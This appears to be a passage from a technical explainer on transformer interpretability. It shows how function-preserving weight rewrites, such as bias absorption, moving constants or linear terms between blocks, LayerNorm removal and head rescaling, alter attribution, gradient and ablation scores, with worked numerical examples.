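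Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, explains this difference and reports a case where it may matter. He trained two rotary language models on 512-token texts, one with query and key biases and one without. Their accuracy was similar at that length (52.75% and 52.37%), but at 4,096 tokens it was 39.55% with the biases and 17.87% without. The comparison doesn't separate the key bias from the query bias, and he later noted that the results at longer lengths were unstable.

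### High biases inside an MLP

A ReLU neuron that is always well above zero carries a constant that one can move to the output bias. If z ≥ c ≥ 0, then

ReLU(z) = ReLU(z − c) + c,

since both sides equal z. If neuron j always satisfies this condition for some c_j, we can subtract c_j from its input bias and add c_j a_j to the block's output bias, where a_j is the vector of the neuron's output weights. In matrix form, b_in becomes b_in − c and b_out becomes b_out + W_out c.

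For example, a neuron with pre-activation 7 and output weights (0, 1) contributes (0, 7) to the write. With c = 2, its activation falls to 5, its contribution falls to (0, 5), and the output bias supplies the remaining (0, 2). The neuron's share falls by two-sevenths, and the block's share stays the same.

Nagel and colleagues introduced this step in 2019 under the name "high-bias absorption". Their cross-layer equalisation, which rescales neurons to even out their weight ranges, can enlarge some biases and so widen the range of activations that 8 bits have to cover. Moving part of a large bias into the next layer narrows that range again. They set

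c = max(0, μ − 3s),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activation. They read both numbers from the batch normalisation parameters, so the method needs no data. If the pre-activation follows a normal distribution, 99.865% of its values lie above μ − 3s, and the identity holds for those values.

The rewrite is only approximate because it gives the wrong output for the remaining values, about one in 740. For example, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, c is 2. A pre-activation of 1.5 should produce 1.5, but the rewritten network produces ReLU(−0.5) + 2 = 2. Real pre-activations may not be normally distributed, so the fraction of errors can be larger.

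Full-precision accuracy on MobileNetV2, the small image classifier from the equalisation experiments, fell slightly, from 71.70% to 71.57%. An exact rewrite would have left it unchanged apart from rounding. Accuracy at 8 bits rose by about one percentage point, so the narrower activation range more than made up for the error.

Mohamed, Cesa and colleagues (2020), in *A Data and Compute Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning*, later applied equalisation and absorption to two versions of MobileNetV2 that detect tumour tissue in medical images. Converting the models to 8 bits lowered their accuracy by 0.35 and 0.25 percentage points. The researchers didn't test absorption separately, so these figures give little evidence of its effect alone.

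In their 2021 white paper, Nagel and colleagues describe an alternative that sets c to the smallest pre-activation found on a small calibration set, or to zero if that value is negative. The rewrite is then exact on the calibration set but is not guaranteed to be exact on other inputs.

A transformer's normaliser makes it possible to find a c that is safe on every input. With the gain and bias folded away, the normalised stream has length at most √d, where d is the width of the stream. A neuron with input weights w and bias b therefore has a pre-activation of at least b − √d |w|, and

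c = max(0, b − √d |w|)

gives an exact rewrite. For d = 2, w = (3, 4) and b = 10, this gives c = 10 − 7.07 = 2.93. With d = 768, the bias would have to exceed 27.7 times the length of the input weights, so few trained neurons are likely to qualify. Any that do are always on and compute a linear function of the normalised stream.

The identity is never exact for GELU when c is positive, but it can be close. For example, GELU(5) is 5.000 to three decimals, and GELU(3) + 2 is 4.996.

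In a plain feed-forward network, absorption moves a constant from one layer to the next, which changes how much each layer's biases appear to contribute to the output. In a transformer, the constant stays inside the MLP block.

### Components that do not read each other

When two components add to the stream before anything reads it, only the sum of their outputs matters, so one can add a vector g to the first component's output and subtract it from the second's.

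GPT-2 has such a pair at its input, where it adds a token embedding e and a learned position embedding p to form the starting vector. Replacing every e by e + g and every p by p − g leaves all starting vectors, and therefore the whole residual stream, unchanged. In direct logit attribution, the token embedding's share of a margin rises by (u ⊙ γ) · g / ρ(x_K), with u, γ and ρ as in the first section, and the position embedding's share falls by the same amount. If the position embedding seems to favour one answer at every position, this may only reflect how the constant is split between the two embeddings. The differences between position embeddings, and between token embeddings, do not depend on g.

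GPT-2 reuses its token embeddings as the unembedding, so the move also adds g to every row of W_U. This preserves the probabilities and margins but changes the logits. Separating the two matrices first preserves the logits too. This move is not available in models that use rotary encoding and have no position embeddings.

The same kind of move works between an attention block and an MLP block if the two run in parallel. In GPT-J and the Pythia models, both read the stream as it was before either wrote to it:

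x_new = x + Attention(N_1(x)) + MLP(N_2(x)).

Adding g to the attention output bias and subtracting it from the MLP output bias preserves the sum of the two outputs on every input, whatever the weights, so this is a symmetry of the architecture. Pythia has both biases. GPT-J has an output bias only on its MLP, so its attention block would first need an added output bias, set to zero.

Let the reading vector be (1, 1), leave out the common factor 1/ρ, and take g = (5, 0):

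| | Write before | Share before | Write after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (1, 0) | 1 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| MLP | (0, 2) | 2 | (−5, 2) | −3 |
| Sum | (1, 2) | 3 | (1, 2) | 3 |

Before the move, both blocks support the answer and the MLP contributes more. Afterwards, attention appears to supply twice the total and the MLP appears to oppose the answer. The function determines only the sum of the two shares and the part of each write that varies with the input, so it doesn't determine which description is right.

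Comparing a block's share across prompts does not fully remove the ambiguity. The move changes a block's write by the same vector on every prompt, but the block's share also depends on the final scale ρ(x_K). If ρ is 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, the move raises attention's share by 5 on the first and by 2.5 on the second, so the difference between the two shares changes by 2.5.

### From one block to the next

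In most transformers, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so moving a constant between them changes what the MLP reads. Without normalisation, the MLP can correct for this. Consider two successive blocks,

x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) and x_2 = x_1 + f_2(x_1),

and replace their functions by

f_1′(x) = f_1(x) + c and f_2′(x) = f_2(x − c) − c.

The middle state becomes x_1 + c. Block 2 subtracts c before computing and again from its output, so the final state is

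(x_1 + c) + f_2(x_1 + c − c) − c = x_1 + f_2(x_1) = x_2.

A constant c can be moved from block 2's output to block 1's by changing only biases. Block 1's output bias increases by c, and block 2's decreases by c. Block 2's input also shifts by c, so its input biases must cancel the shift. If block 2 is an MLP, b_in becomes b_in − W_in c. If it is an attention block, its query, key and value biases decrease by W_Q c, W_K c and W_V c. The constant can also pass through several blocks before one removes it, provided the input biases of every block that receives it are adjusted in the same way. In a network without normalisers but with all these biases, the move leaves the output exactly unchanged for all weights and inputs.

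In this example, the starting vector is (1, 0) and the reading vector is (1, 1). On a stream (p, q), block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p)) and block 2 writes (ReLU(p + q), 0). We move c = (0, 3), which gives block 2's neuron a bias of −3.

| | Original write | Share | New write | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Block 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Block 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, −3) | −1 |
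| Final state | (3, 1) | 4 | (3, 1) | 4 |

The neuron in block 2 now computes ReLU(1 + 4 − 3) = 2, as before. Each write has changed only by a constant, so no input-dependent computation has moved. But the blocks' shares have changed from 1 and 2 to 4 and −1.

A normaliser before block 2 prevents the correction, because it divides the constant by a scale that depends on the rest of the stream. Take RMSNorm with gain 1, and suppose block 1 adds c = (0, −1) to two possible streams:

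| Original stream | Block 2 reads | Stream after adding c | Block 2 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (7, 0) | (1.41, 0) |

Block 2 used to receive different vectors for the two streams and now receives the same vector for both. If its output depended on the difference, no choice of weights for block 2 can restore that output, so the move does not work in general.

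In models with LayerNorm, the one exception is multiples of the all-ones vector, which can move freely between blocks because LayerNorm removes them. But their share is zero in a correctly computed attribution.

Moving a constant that is small compared with the stream approximately preserves the function. Adding c changes the scale by at most ρ(c), so if the stream has a root mean square of 5 and the constant 0.05, the scale changes by at most 1%. Subtracting Wc/5 from the biases of block 2's readers then approximately compensates for the constant. The approximation gets worse the more the scale varies between inputs. In the GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned to divide by a constant, the scale doesn't vary, so the move between successive blocks is exact again.

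Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, study whether an attention block can supply a constant that would otherwise enter the stream after the following MLP. They argue that no change to the attention weights or biases can do this exactly if the MLP stays fixed and both blocks use RMSNorm. For example, changing the value bias adds a constant before the MLP, and the MLP's response to that constant depends on the rest of the stream. Their argument concerns an exact match on every non-zero stream, including streams that no prompt produces, so it doesn't rule out a close match on ordinary text.

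Their experiments also show how much a constant can affect a model when nothing compensates for it. They kept the original weights fixed, trained one vector for each attention–MLP pair, and added it to the stream after the MLP at every position and on every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised mean accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA, a common method that trains a small update to each weight matrix. A constant can change different outputs differently because later blocks process it together with the rest of the stream, an effect that its direct share of a logit doesn't include.

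### Models without biases

Many recent models have no biases to move. Gröger and colleagues list the bias terms in the blocks of the 18 models they tested. Thirteen have none, including all those from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. Moving a constant between blocks in one of these models would require new parameters, which would change the architecture.

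The other five are Qwen2.5 models, which have query, key and value biases but no output biases. They use rotary encoding, so their key biases do not generally cancel. Their value biases still add a constant to the attention block's write, but there is no output bias to fold it into. Constants cannot be moved between heads either, except at special weights. The total constant is W_O b_V, where W_O now contains the output weights of all heads and b_V contains all their value biases. In these models W_O is square and, for almost all weights, invertible, so the total determines each head's contribution.

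## Can a rewrite move a real computation from one block to another?

A rewrite that moves a constant from one block to another leaves all input-dependent computation in its original block. Input-dependent computation can also move, but only if the weights meet special conditions. Even then, a normaliser between the blocks generally prevents the move, so ordinary transformers allow it only at very unusual weights.

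### Moving a linear computation

Consider two MLP blocks without normalisers,

x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) and x_2 = x_1 + f_2(x_1).

Suppose block 2 writes f_2(x) = g(x) + v(w · x) to the stream, where x is the stream it reads. The linear term v(w · x) measures the stream along a direction w and writes the result along a direction v, and g(x) is everything else the block writes.

To take over the linear term, block 1 has to compute a linear function with non-linear neurons. Two neurons are enough. GELU(z) = zΦ(z), and Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, so

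GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z[Φ(z) + Φ(−z)] = z.

For any z, GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z. For example, GELU(1) is 0.841 and GELU(−1) is −0.159, a difference of 1. If one neuron has input weights w and output weights v, and another has −w and −v, their outputs therefore sum to v(w · x). The same identity holds for ReLU and SiLU.

Assume for now that w · v = 0 and that block 1 never writes along w, so w · x_1 = w · x_0. The transfer takes three changes:

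1. Block 1 adds v(w · x_0) to its write, using two spare neurons. The middle state becomes x_1′ = x_1 + v(w · x_0) = (I + v wᵀ)x_1.
2. Every matrix W in block 2 that reads the stream becomes W(I − v wᵀ). Since w · v = 0, the product (I − v wᵀ)(I + v wᵀ) is I, so block 2's neurons receive their old inputs.
3. Block 2 subtracts v(w · x_1′) from its write. This equals v(w · x_0), because v has no component along w, so the final state is x_2 as before.

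Block 2 originally wrote v(w · x), so the subtraction cancels that term. We can delete the two neurons that computed it, and block 1 now does the computation.

As an example, let w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so the linear term copies the first coordinate of the stream into the second. The reading vector is (1, 1), and there is no final normaliser. On a stream (p, q), block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p)) and block 2 writes (ReLU(q − p), p). After the transfer, block 1 writes (0, ReLU(p) + p). The input weights of block 2's remaining neuron change from (−1, 1) to (−2, 1), so block 2 writes (ReLU(q − 2p), 0).

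| | Original write | Share | New write | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input (2, 1)** | | | | |
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Block 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Block 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Final state | (3, 5) | 8 | (3, 5) | 8 |
| **Input (−3, 1)** | | | | |
| Embedding | (−3, 1) | −2 | (−3, 1) | −2 |
| Block 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −3) | −3 |
| Block 2 | (4, −3) | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 |
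| Final state | (1, −2) | −1 | (1, −2) | −1 |

Block 1's share rises by 2 on one input and falls by 3 on the other, whereas moving a constant would change both by the same amount. Direct logit attribution is correct for both networks, which compute the same function but divide the computation differently between their blocks.

A rewrite can change the attributions even if block 2 never computed v(w · x). If block 2 also has two spare neurons, block 1 can add the term and block 2 can subtract it. Multiplying v by a large number then makes the two blocks' attributions as large as we like, with opposite signs, except on inputs where w · x is zero or v has no effect on the output.

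The two assumptions only simplify the algebra. If block 1 does write along w, we also multiply its output weights and output bias by (I + v wᵀ). An attention block between the two MLPs needs the same change to its output weights and bias, and its readers need the same correction as block 2's. If w · v is not zero, we replace (I − v wᵀ) with the correct inverse of (I + v wᵀ), which exists unless w · v = −1. The transfer still requires the spare neurons.

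Rotating each block separately requires a correction. In a model without normalisers, a block can also write that correction, using two neurons for each independent direction. For GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, an arbitrary change of coordinates could use up to 1,536 of an MLP's 3,072 neurons.

Gated MLPs without biases cannot compute the linear term exactly if their input is unnormalised. Each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so halving a small input cuts the output to about a quarter, whereas a linear function would halve it. Adding a bias to the gate makes the exact linear term possible, because a neuron with a constant gate value computes a linear function of the stream.

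### Moving a non-linear neuron

Suppose a neuron reads r · x + b and writes aσ(r · x + b), and we want to move it to the next MLP block, past the attention block in between. Without normalisers, this preserves the output if three conditions hold:

- The next MLP has an empty slot, such as a neuron whose output weights are all zero.
- The reading r · x is the same at the new position. It is enough that neither the attention block nor the other neurons of the old MLP write along r. (The neuron's bias can absorb a constant.)
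- No component reads the neuron's output before the neuron reaches its new position. The readers of the attention block and of the next MLP must therefore all ignore the direction a.

The third condition applies to the next MLP because all its neurons read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Once the neuron is moved into that MLP, the other neurons there no longer receive its output.

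For example, let the stream be (2, 1, 0). Neuron N applies ReLU to the first coordinate and adds the result to the third. Neuron M, in the next MLP, adds its output to the second coordinate. The attention block writes nothing.

| What M reads | Final state with N in the first MLP | Final state with N in the second MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Sum of second and third coordinates | (2, 4, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

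In the first row, N can sit in either block, and its contribution of 2 to the third coordinate goes to whichever block contains N. In the second row, M depends on N's output, so moving N changes the result.

The linear transfer did not need the third condition because the readers could use a fixed matrix to remove the added vector, v(w · x), since w · x was still available in the stream. A linear reader cannot generally reconstruct σ(r · x + b) from the stream, so moving the non-linear neuron requires that its output not affect any intermediate reader. Swapping the two neurons of the toy network in the third section changed the output both because block 2's neuron read the coordinate that block 1 wrote and because of the normalisers.

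### Why these moves are not symmetries

A symmetry has to work for all weights. Van Nierop adds that one must be able to specify its rule without knowing the weights, so that it applies equally before, during and after training. Neuron permutations meet this requirement, since any two neurons in an MLP block can swap places whatever they compute. The moves between blocks do not meet it, because one has to inspect the weights to find an empty slot and check that certain directions are exactly perpendicular. Almost any small random change to the weights would destroy both properties.

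Adding empty neurons would make the linear transfer possible for any weights of the original network, but it would widen the MLP and so change the architecture. The enlarged network would still need special starting weights, because the new neurons must be empty.

### What a normaliser does to both moves

With RMSNorm, block 1 receives x_0/ρ(x_0) and block 2 receives x_1/ρ(x_1). Even if w · x_0 and w · x_1 are equal, RMSNorm divides them by different numbers. To reproduce block 2's linear term, block 1 would have to multiply w · x_0/ρ(x_0) by ρ(x_0)/ρ(x_1), which varies from token to token.

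Suppose block 1 contains one ReLU neuron with input weights (−1, 2) and output weights (0, 6), and the computation we want to move reads the first coordinate.

| Stream before block 1 | Block 1 reads | Stream before block 2 | Block 2 reads | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 |
| (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |

The output weights would have to shrink the reading to a fifth for one token and leave it unchanged for the other, which no fixed weight can do. The same mismatch affects a non-linear neuron, because its input changes size when the neuron moves. A neuron with a bias may even switch on at one depth and off at the other.

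Measurements in trained models suggest the variation is large. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the attention block in layer 3 raises the length of the first token's stream from about 500 to 3,600, and that this stream is typically almost ten times as long as other tokens' streams. A reading moved across that block would need to be corrected by a factor of about seven at the first position and by a different factor at other positions.

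The normaliser also undermines the condition that nothing reads the moved neuron's output. Moving the neuron changes the length of the stream in between, which affects every reader, including those that don't read the neuron's direction. Baroni and colleagues point out that, in general, LayerNorm's scale lets each component affect almost every later one.

### Carrying the divisor along the skip connection

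*FPTQuant*, the low-precision method from the section on rescaling, includes a transform that handles the varying divisor by passing it forward for each token. Van Breugel and colleagues observe that the stream's scale can vary greatly between tokens, which makes activations hard to store in few bits. They therefore normalise the skip connection as well as the input to each block.

In the notation used here, let s_k = 1/ρ(x_(k-1)) for the token in question. The transformed network carries s_k x_(k-1) into block k, and multiplies the block's write by the same number. Their sum is

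s_k x_(k-1) + s_k w_k = s_k x_k,

which is the old state at a new scale. The network normalises this state before the next block and updates the factor by dividing s_k by the root mean square of s_k x_k. The result is s_(k+1) = 1/ρ(x_k), so the network never needs to restore the original stream. The final RMSNorm removes whatever scale is left, and the logits stay the same, apart from the effect of ε.

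Applied to the toy network from the first section, the transform gives:

| | Ordinary network | With per-token rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Write of block 1 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Stream entering block 2 | (7, −1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Write of block 2 | (0, 18) | (0, 3.6) |
| Final stream | (7, 17) | (1.4, 3.4) |
| Final scale | 13 | 2.6 |
| Margin | 1.31 | 1.31 |

Block 2's write is three times as long as block 1's in the ordinary network but shorter than block 1's after rescaling. Each block still computes the same function of the same normalised input, so rescaling can reverse a ranking of blocks by write length without moving any computation between them.

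Direct logit attribution gives the same shares after the rewrite if it applies the later divisions to each write. The embedding writes −1 to the second coordinate, and the division before block 2 reduces this to −0.2, so the embedding's share is −0.2/2.6 = −0.08, as in the original model. Omitting that division changes the embedding's share to −0.38 and makes the shares add up to 1.31 instead of 1.00.

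Van Breugel and colleagues multiply by s_k inside each block, before its last matrix, so that the activations there have fewer extreme values. This works because a matrix without a bias gives the same result whether the scaling comes before or after it. In one MLP of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the kurtosis of the hidden activations fell from 2,278 to 544. Kurtosis measures how heavily extreme values dominate.

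This transform adds a normaliser to the skip connection and multiplies each write by a number the network computes for each token. An ordinary pre-norm transformer can do neither, so the transform is not a rewrite of the weights.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Another way to deal with the varying divisor is to train the network to work without it. Stefan Heimersheim presented a method for this in 2024, and Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. They replace the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant while fine-tuning the model.

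Replacing all the normalisers at once damages the model beyond repair, so the replacement proceeds in stages. The normalisers before the MLPs go first, one layer at a time, followed by those that feed the queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. The constant is the average standard deviation at the moment of replacement, and the model trains for a while after each step. An extra loss term pushes the streams at different positions towards similar standard deviations. This term was unnecessary for GPT-2 Small, but the larger models needed it.

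Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replace all the chosen normalisers together. Each one computes a weighted mix of ordinary LayerNorm and a fixed linear map, and a single mixing weight shared by the whole network gradually shifts from LayerNorm to the linear map. They tested one version that keeps the final LayerNorm and another that removes it too. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, in nats per token.

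| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Performance drops only slightly on this data, but the mean loss rises sharply on The Pile, a more varied collection of text. There, Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, against 2.47 for the control. Its median loss was 1.09, only slightly higher than the original model's 1.01, so the high mean came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. Baroni and colleagues also found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control models.

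Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normaliser is the hardest to remove. It prevents the length of the final stream from affecting the logits. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, lengthening the stream makes the prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps increasing the length unless a separate loss term holds it near a fixed target.

#### What happened to attribution and to entropy neurons

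Constant divisors make direct logit attribution exact, as the section on folding reported. They did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, and they infer that other non-linearities in the network cause the method's errors.

Part of the improvement in direct attribution came from disabling a mechanism that direct attribution cannot measure. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP have large weights but add nearly the same amount to every logit, and a shift shared by all logits cancels in the softmax. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons because they make predictions more or less certain by changing the length of the final residual stream, and hence the LayerNorm divisor.

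Suppose the final stream is (7, 1), and the margin between two tokens depends only on the first coordinate, with reading vector (1, 0). An entropy neuron writes (0, 16):

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Final stream | (7, 1) | (7, 17) |
| RMSNorm's divisor | 5 | 13 |
| Margin with RMSNorm | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Probability of A, if A and B are the only tokens | 80% | 63% |
| Margin with the divisor fixed at 5 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

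Direct logit attribution gives the neuron a share of zero in both networks. This misses its whole effect in the network with RMSNorm, but is correct in the network with a fixed divisor, where the neuron has no effect.

Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the version without LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss of the original model, raised it much less in the control, and had no effect on it in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone therefore explains some of the weakening, but only the fixed divisor in the version without LayerNorm makes the mechanism impossible.

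The modified model also became more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons does not explain all of this.

#### Why the transfers become possible

Once every LayerNorm divisor is a constant, each LayerNorm is a fixed affine map that we can fold into the weights that read its output. The blocks then follow x_k = x_(k-1) + f_k(x_(k-1)) with no normalisers in between, the form both transfers require. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU and have biases, so a pair of spare neurons can move a linear term exactly from one MLP to another. Moving a non-linear neuron still requires that nothing in between changes its input or reads its output.

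The transfers leave the final stream unchanged, so removing the internal normalisers is enough for them to work. They therefore also work in the version by Kanavalau and colleagues that keeps the final LayerNorm. In that version, an entropy neuron could in principle still work, and direct logit attribution still has to hold the final scale fixed.

A block's share is therefore easiest to change in the models where direct logit attribution is exact. If we gave every MLP two empty neurons, we could shift linear computation between blocks at will, and the attribution would change each time and still be correct.

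### How close trained layers come to being interchangeable

Several recent studies swap, merge or parallelise neighbouring parts of trained models. They treat an attention block and the MLP after it as one unit. If f and g are the total writes of two neighbouring units, swapping them preserves the output for certain when

g(x + f(x)) − g(x) = f(x + g(x)) − f(x)

for every stream x that reaches them. (For simplicity, the notation again shows only one position.) The left side is the change in g's write caused by f running first, and the right side is the change in f's write caused by g running first. Both are zero if the units ignore each other.

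In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) swapped the weights of nearby units and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero only when they are identical. The best of the many swaps tested gave small average divergences of 0.001 nats in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.023 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.056 in Qwen3-8B. An average over sample text can't establish that the probabilities are identical on every input.

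If swapping two units barely changes the output, that is only weak evidence that work could move from one to the other. Garcia argues that it implies each unit's write is nearly independent of the other's, but it only implies that the units have nearly equal effects on each other's writes, and those effects can be large. For example, two identical units can always swap places, even if each depends heavily on the other. If both write a copy of the stream, an input of 1 becomes 2 and then 4 in either order, but running them independently and adding both writes to the input gives 3.

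Running units in parallel tests their independence more directly, because each unit then loses access to the other's output. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tried this and other changes on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 units and a perplexity of 6.2:

| Change | Units affected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random reordering | 15–25 | 9.1 |
| Running all of them in parallel | 17–27 | 9.3 |
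| Running neighbours in parallel, two at a time | 4–29 | 9.1 |

The model still works after each change, but a change that raises perplexity by almost half is far from exact. Calvo González and colleagues note that their parallel version is not numerically equivalent to the original because of where the normalisers are placed. Even without normalisers, running units in parallel removes the first unit's effect on the second.

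*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single units had little effect except near the input, but swapping longer runs of units quickly lowered an ordinary model's accuracy. Models that had gained layers during training lost relatively little accuracy when runs of up to four units were swapped.

Merging two units by averaging their weights works much worse than replacing one unit's weights with the other's. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that replacing a unit's weights with those of its most similar neighbour changed the predictions by only 0.036 nats on average, while averaging the two units' weights raised perplexity by 677%. This is probably because of the symmetries inside a block. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so averaging combines neurons with unrelated functions.

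*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) came closest to moving work into an earlier block. The method deletes a run of consecutive units and uses sample text to fit a linear map T, chosen so that applying T to the output of the last MLP before the gap reproduces the stream after the gap as closely as possible. It then multiplies T into that MLP's output weights, so that one block approximates the combined effect of the deleted units. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed, average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell from 45.3% to 41.9%. Accuracy on CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, fell from 41.6% to 25.2%, while a few other scores rose slightly.

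## Which ablation and gradient methods give the same answer after a rewrite?

If a rewrite only changes the coordinates of an activation or adds a constant to it, any method that compares the activation with its value on other inputs gives the same answer as before. These methods include mean ablation, resample ablation, activation patching, attribution patching and conductance. Zero ablation and gradient times activation compare the activation with zero, so adding a constant changes their scores. Gradient norms can change when a rewrite stretches the activation. If a rewrite moves input-dependent computation to another block, the scores of all these methods can change.

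### How gradients transform

Let a be an activation anywhere in the network, such as a block's write or the hidden neurons of an MLP, and let g be the gradient of the margin m with respect to a. Suppose a rewrite replaces a by

a′ = Aa + c,

where the invertible matrix A and the vector c are the same on every input, and the later weights undo the change. Rotating the stream, reordering or rescaling neurons, and moving constants all have this form. When a changes by a small step δ, a′ changes by Aδ, and the margin changes by the same amount in both networks. So g · δ = g′ · Aδ = (Aᵀg′) · δ for every δ, which gives g = Aᵀg′, or

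g′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* states this law for gradients with respect to weights and notes that it extends to activations. When A is a single number, the law gives the result that doubling a weight halves its gradient.

Now let b be a reference value for the activation, such as its value on another prompt, which the rewrite turns into b′ = Ab + c. Then

g′ · (a′ − b′) = g · A⁻¹A(a − b) = g · (a − b),

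g′ · a′ = g · a + g · A⁻¹c.

The constant cancels in the first formula but not in the second. The table shows both for a = (3, 1), g = (1, 2) and b = (1, 0).

| Rewrite | Activation | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times activation | Gradient times difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Halve the second coordinate | (3, 0.5) | (1, 4) | 4.12 | 5 | 4 |
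| Add (0, 5) | (3, 6) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 15 | 4 |

Every gradient keeps its norm only if A is orthogonal. In that case (A⁻¹)ᵀ = A, so the gradient rotates with the activation. For gradients with respect to weights, *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) describes the direction of steepest descent as the same vector in a different basis.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation can change its gradient times activation even when the network's output stays the same. This happens when tanh neurons replace sigmoid neurons, which *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) treats as an affine change of activation that preserves the final output. The replacement changes the activation function, so it is not purely a rewrite of the weights. Since tanh(z/2) = 2 sigmoid(z) − 1, a sigmoid activation a becomes 2a − 1, and the next layer can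 compensate with halved weights and a different bias. Suppose a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 and the margin rises by 4 per unit of its output. Its gradient times activation is 2. The equivalent tanh neuron outputs 0, so its gradient times activation is 0.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the same problem with input images. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of handwritten digits and adjusted the first layer's biases so that a small classifier's outputs stayed the same. The gradients did not change, but gradient times input produced different heatmaps. They also tested integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two. It gave the same heatmap with a black reference image, because the value for black shifted by the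 same amount as the input. With an all-zero reference, the heatmap changed.

The black reference also failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift, because they defined "black" as the lowest pixel value in the data, which did not carry the pattern. A reference has to undergo the same change as the activation it is compared with. Values that the network computes on other inputs do this automatically, but a fixed vector such as zero does not. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference among five choices that studies should report, and conclude that no such method is free of assumptions.

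### Gradient norms

In the residual stream of an ordinary transformer, the only coordinate changes that affect the gradient are rotations, possibly multiplied by one constant for the whole network. These changes therefore don't alter the ranking of blocks by the norm of the gradient with respect to what each block writes to the stream. Gradients with respect to weights are less stable, because every attention head can be rescaled separately.

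*Same Function, Different Gradients* multiplies a head's query matrix by c and divides its key matrix by c, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. This divides the query matrix's gradient by c and multiplies the key matrix's gradient by c. If both gradients start with norm 1, their joint norm becomes √(c² + 1/c²), which is 1.41 for c = 1 and about 10 for c = 10. The joint norm has no upper limit, so rescaling the heads separately can rank them in any order by this norm, provided that none of the gradients is zero.

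In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, rescaling the weights changed none of the predicted labels. But in the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Such changes matter if researchers use the ranking to decide which heads to delete. In one sentiment classifier, deleting the 22 heads ranked lowest using the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, while deleting the 22 ranked lowest using the rescaled weights left it at 94.84%. The two sets differed in only four heads.

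This was the largest gap in 14 such pruning tests, and the rescalings were deliberate. Balancing the paired matrices in eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, so the imbalance in ordinary trained weights is mild. But milder rescaling also changed the rankings in a separate set of tests on one classifier. The average overlap in the top three heads was 0.787 after mild rescaling and 0.512 after aggressive rescaling.

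In the paper, ranking heads instead by the effect of removing their outputs gave the same top three in all 66 tests. We would expect this, since rescaling doesn't change a head's output. The tests did not include moving constants between components, which can change the effect of removing a head.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

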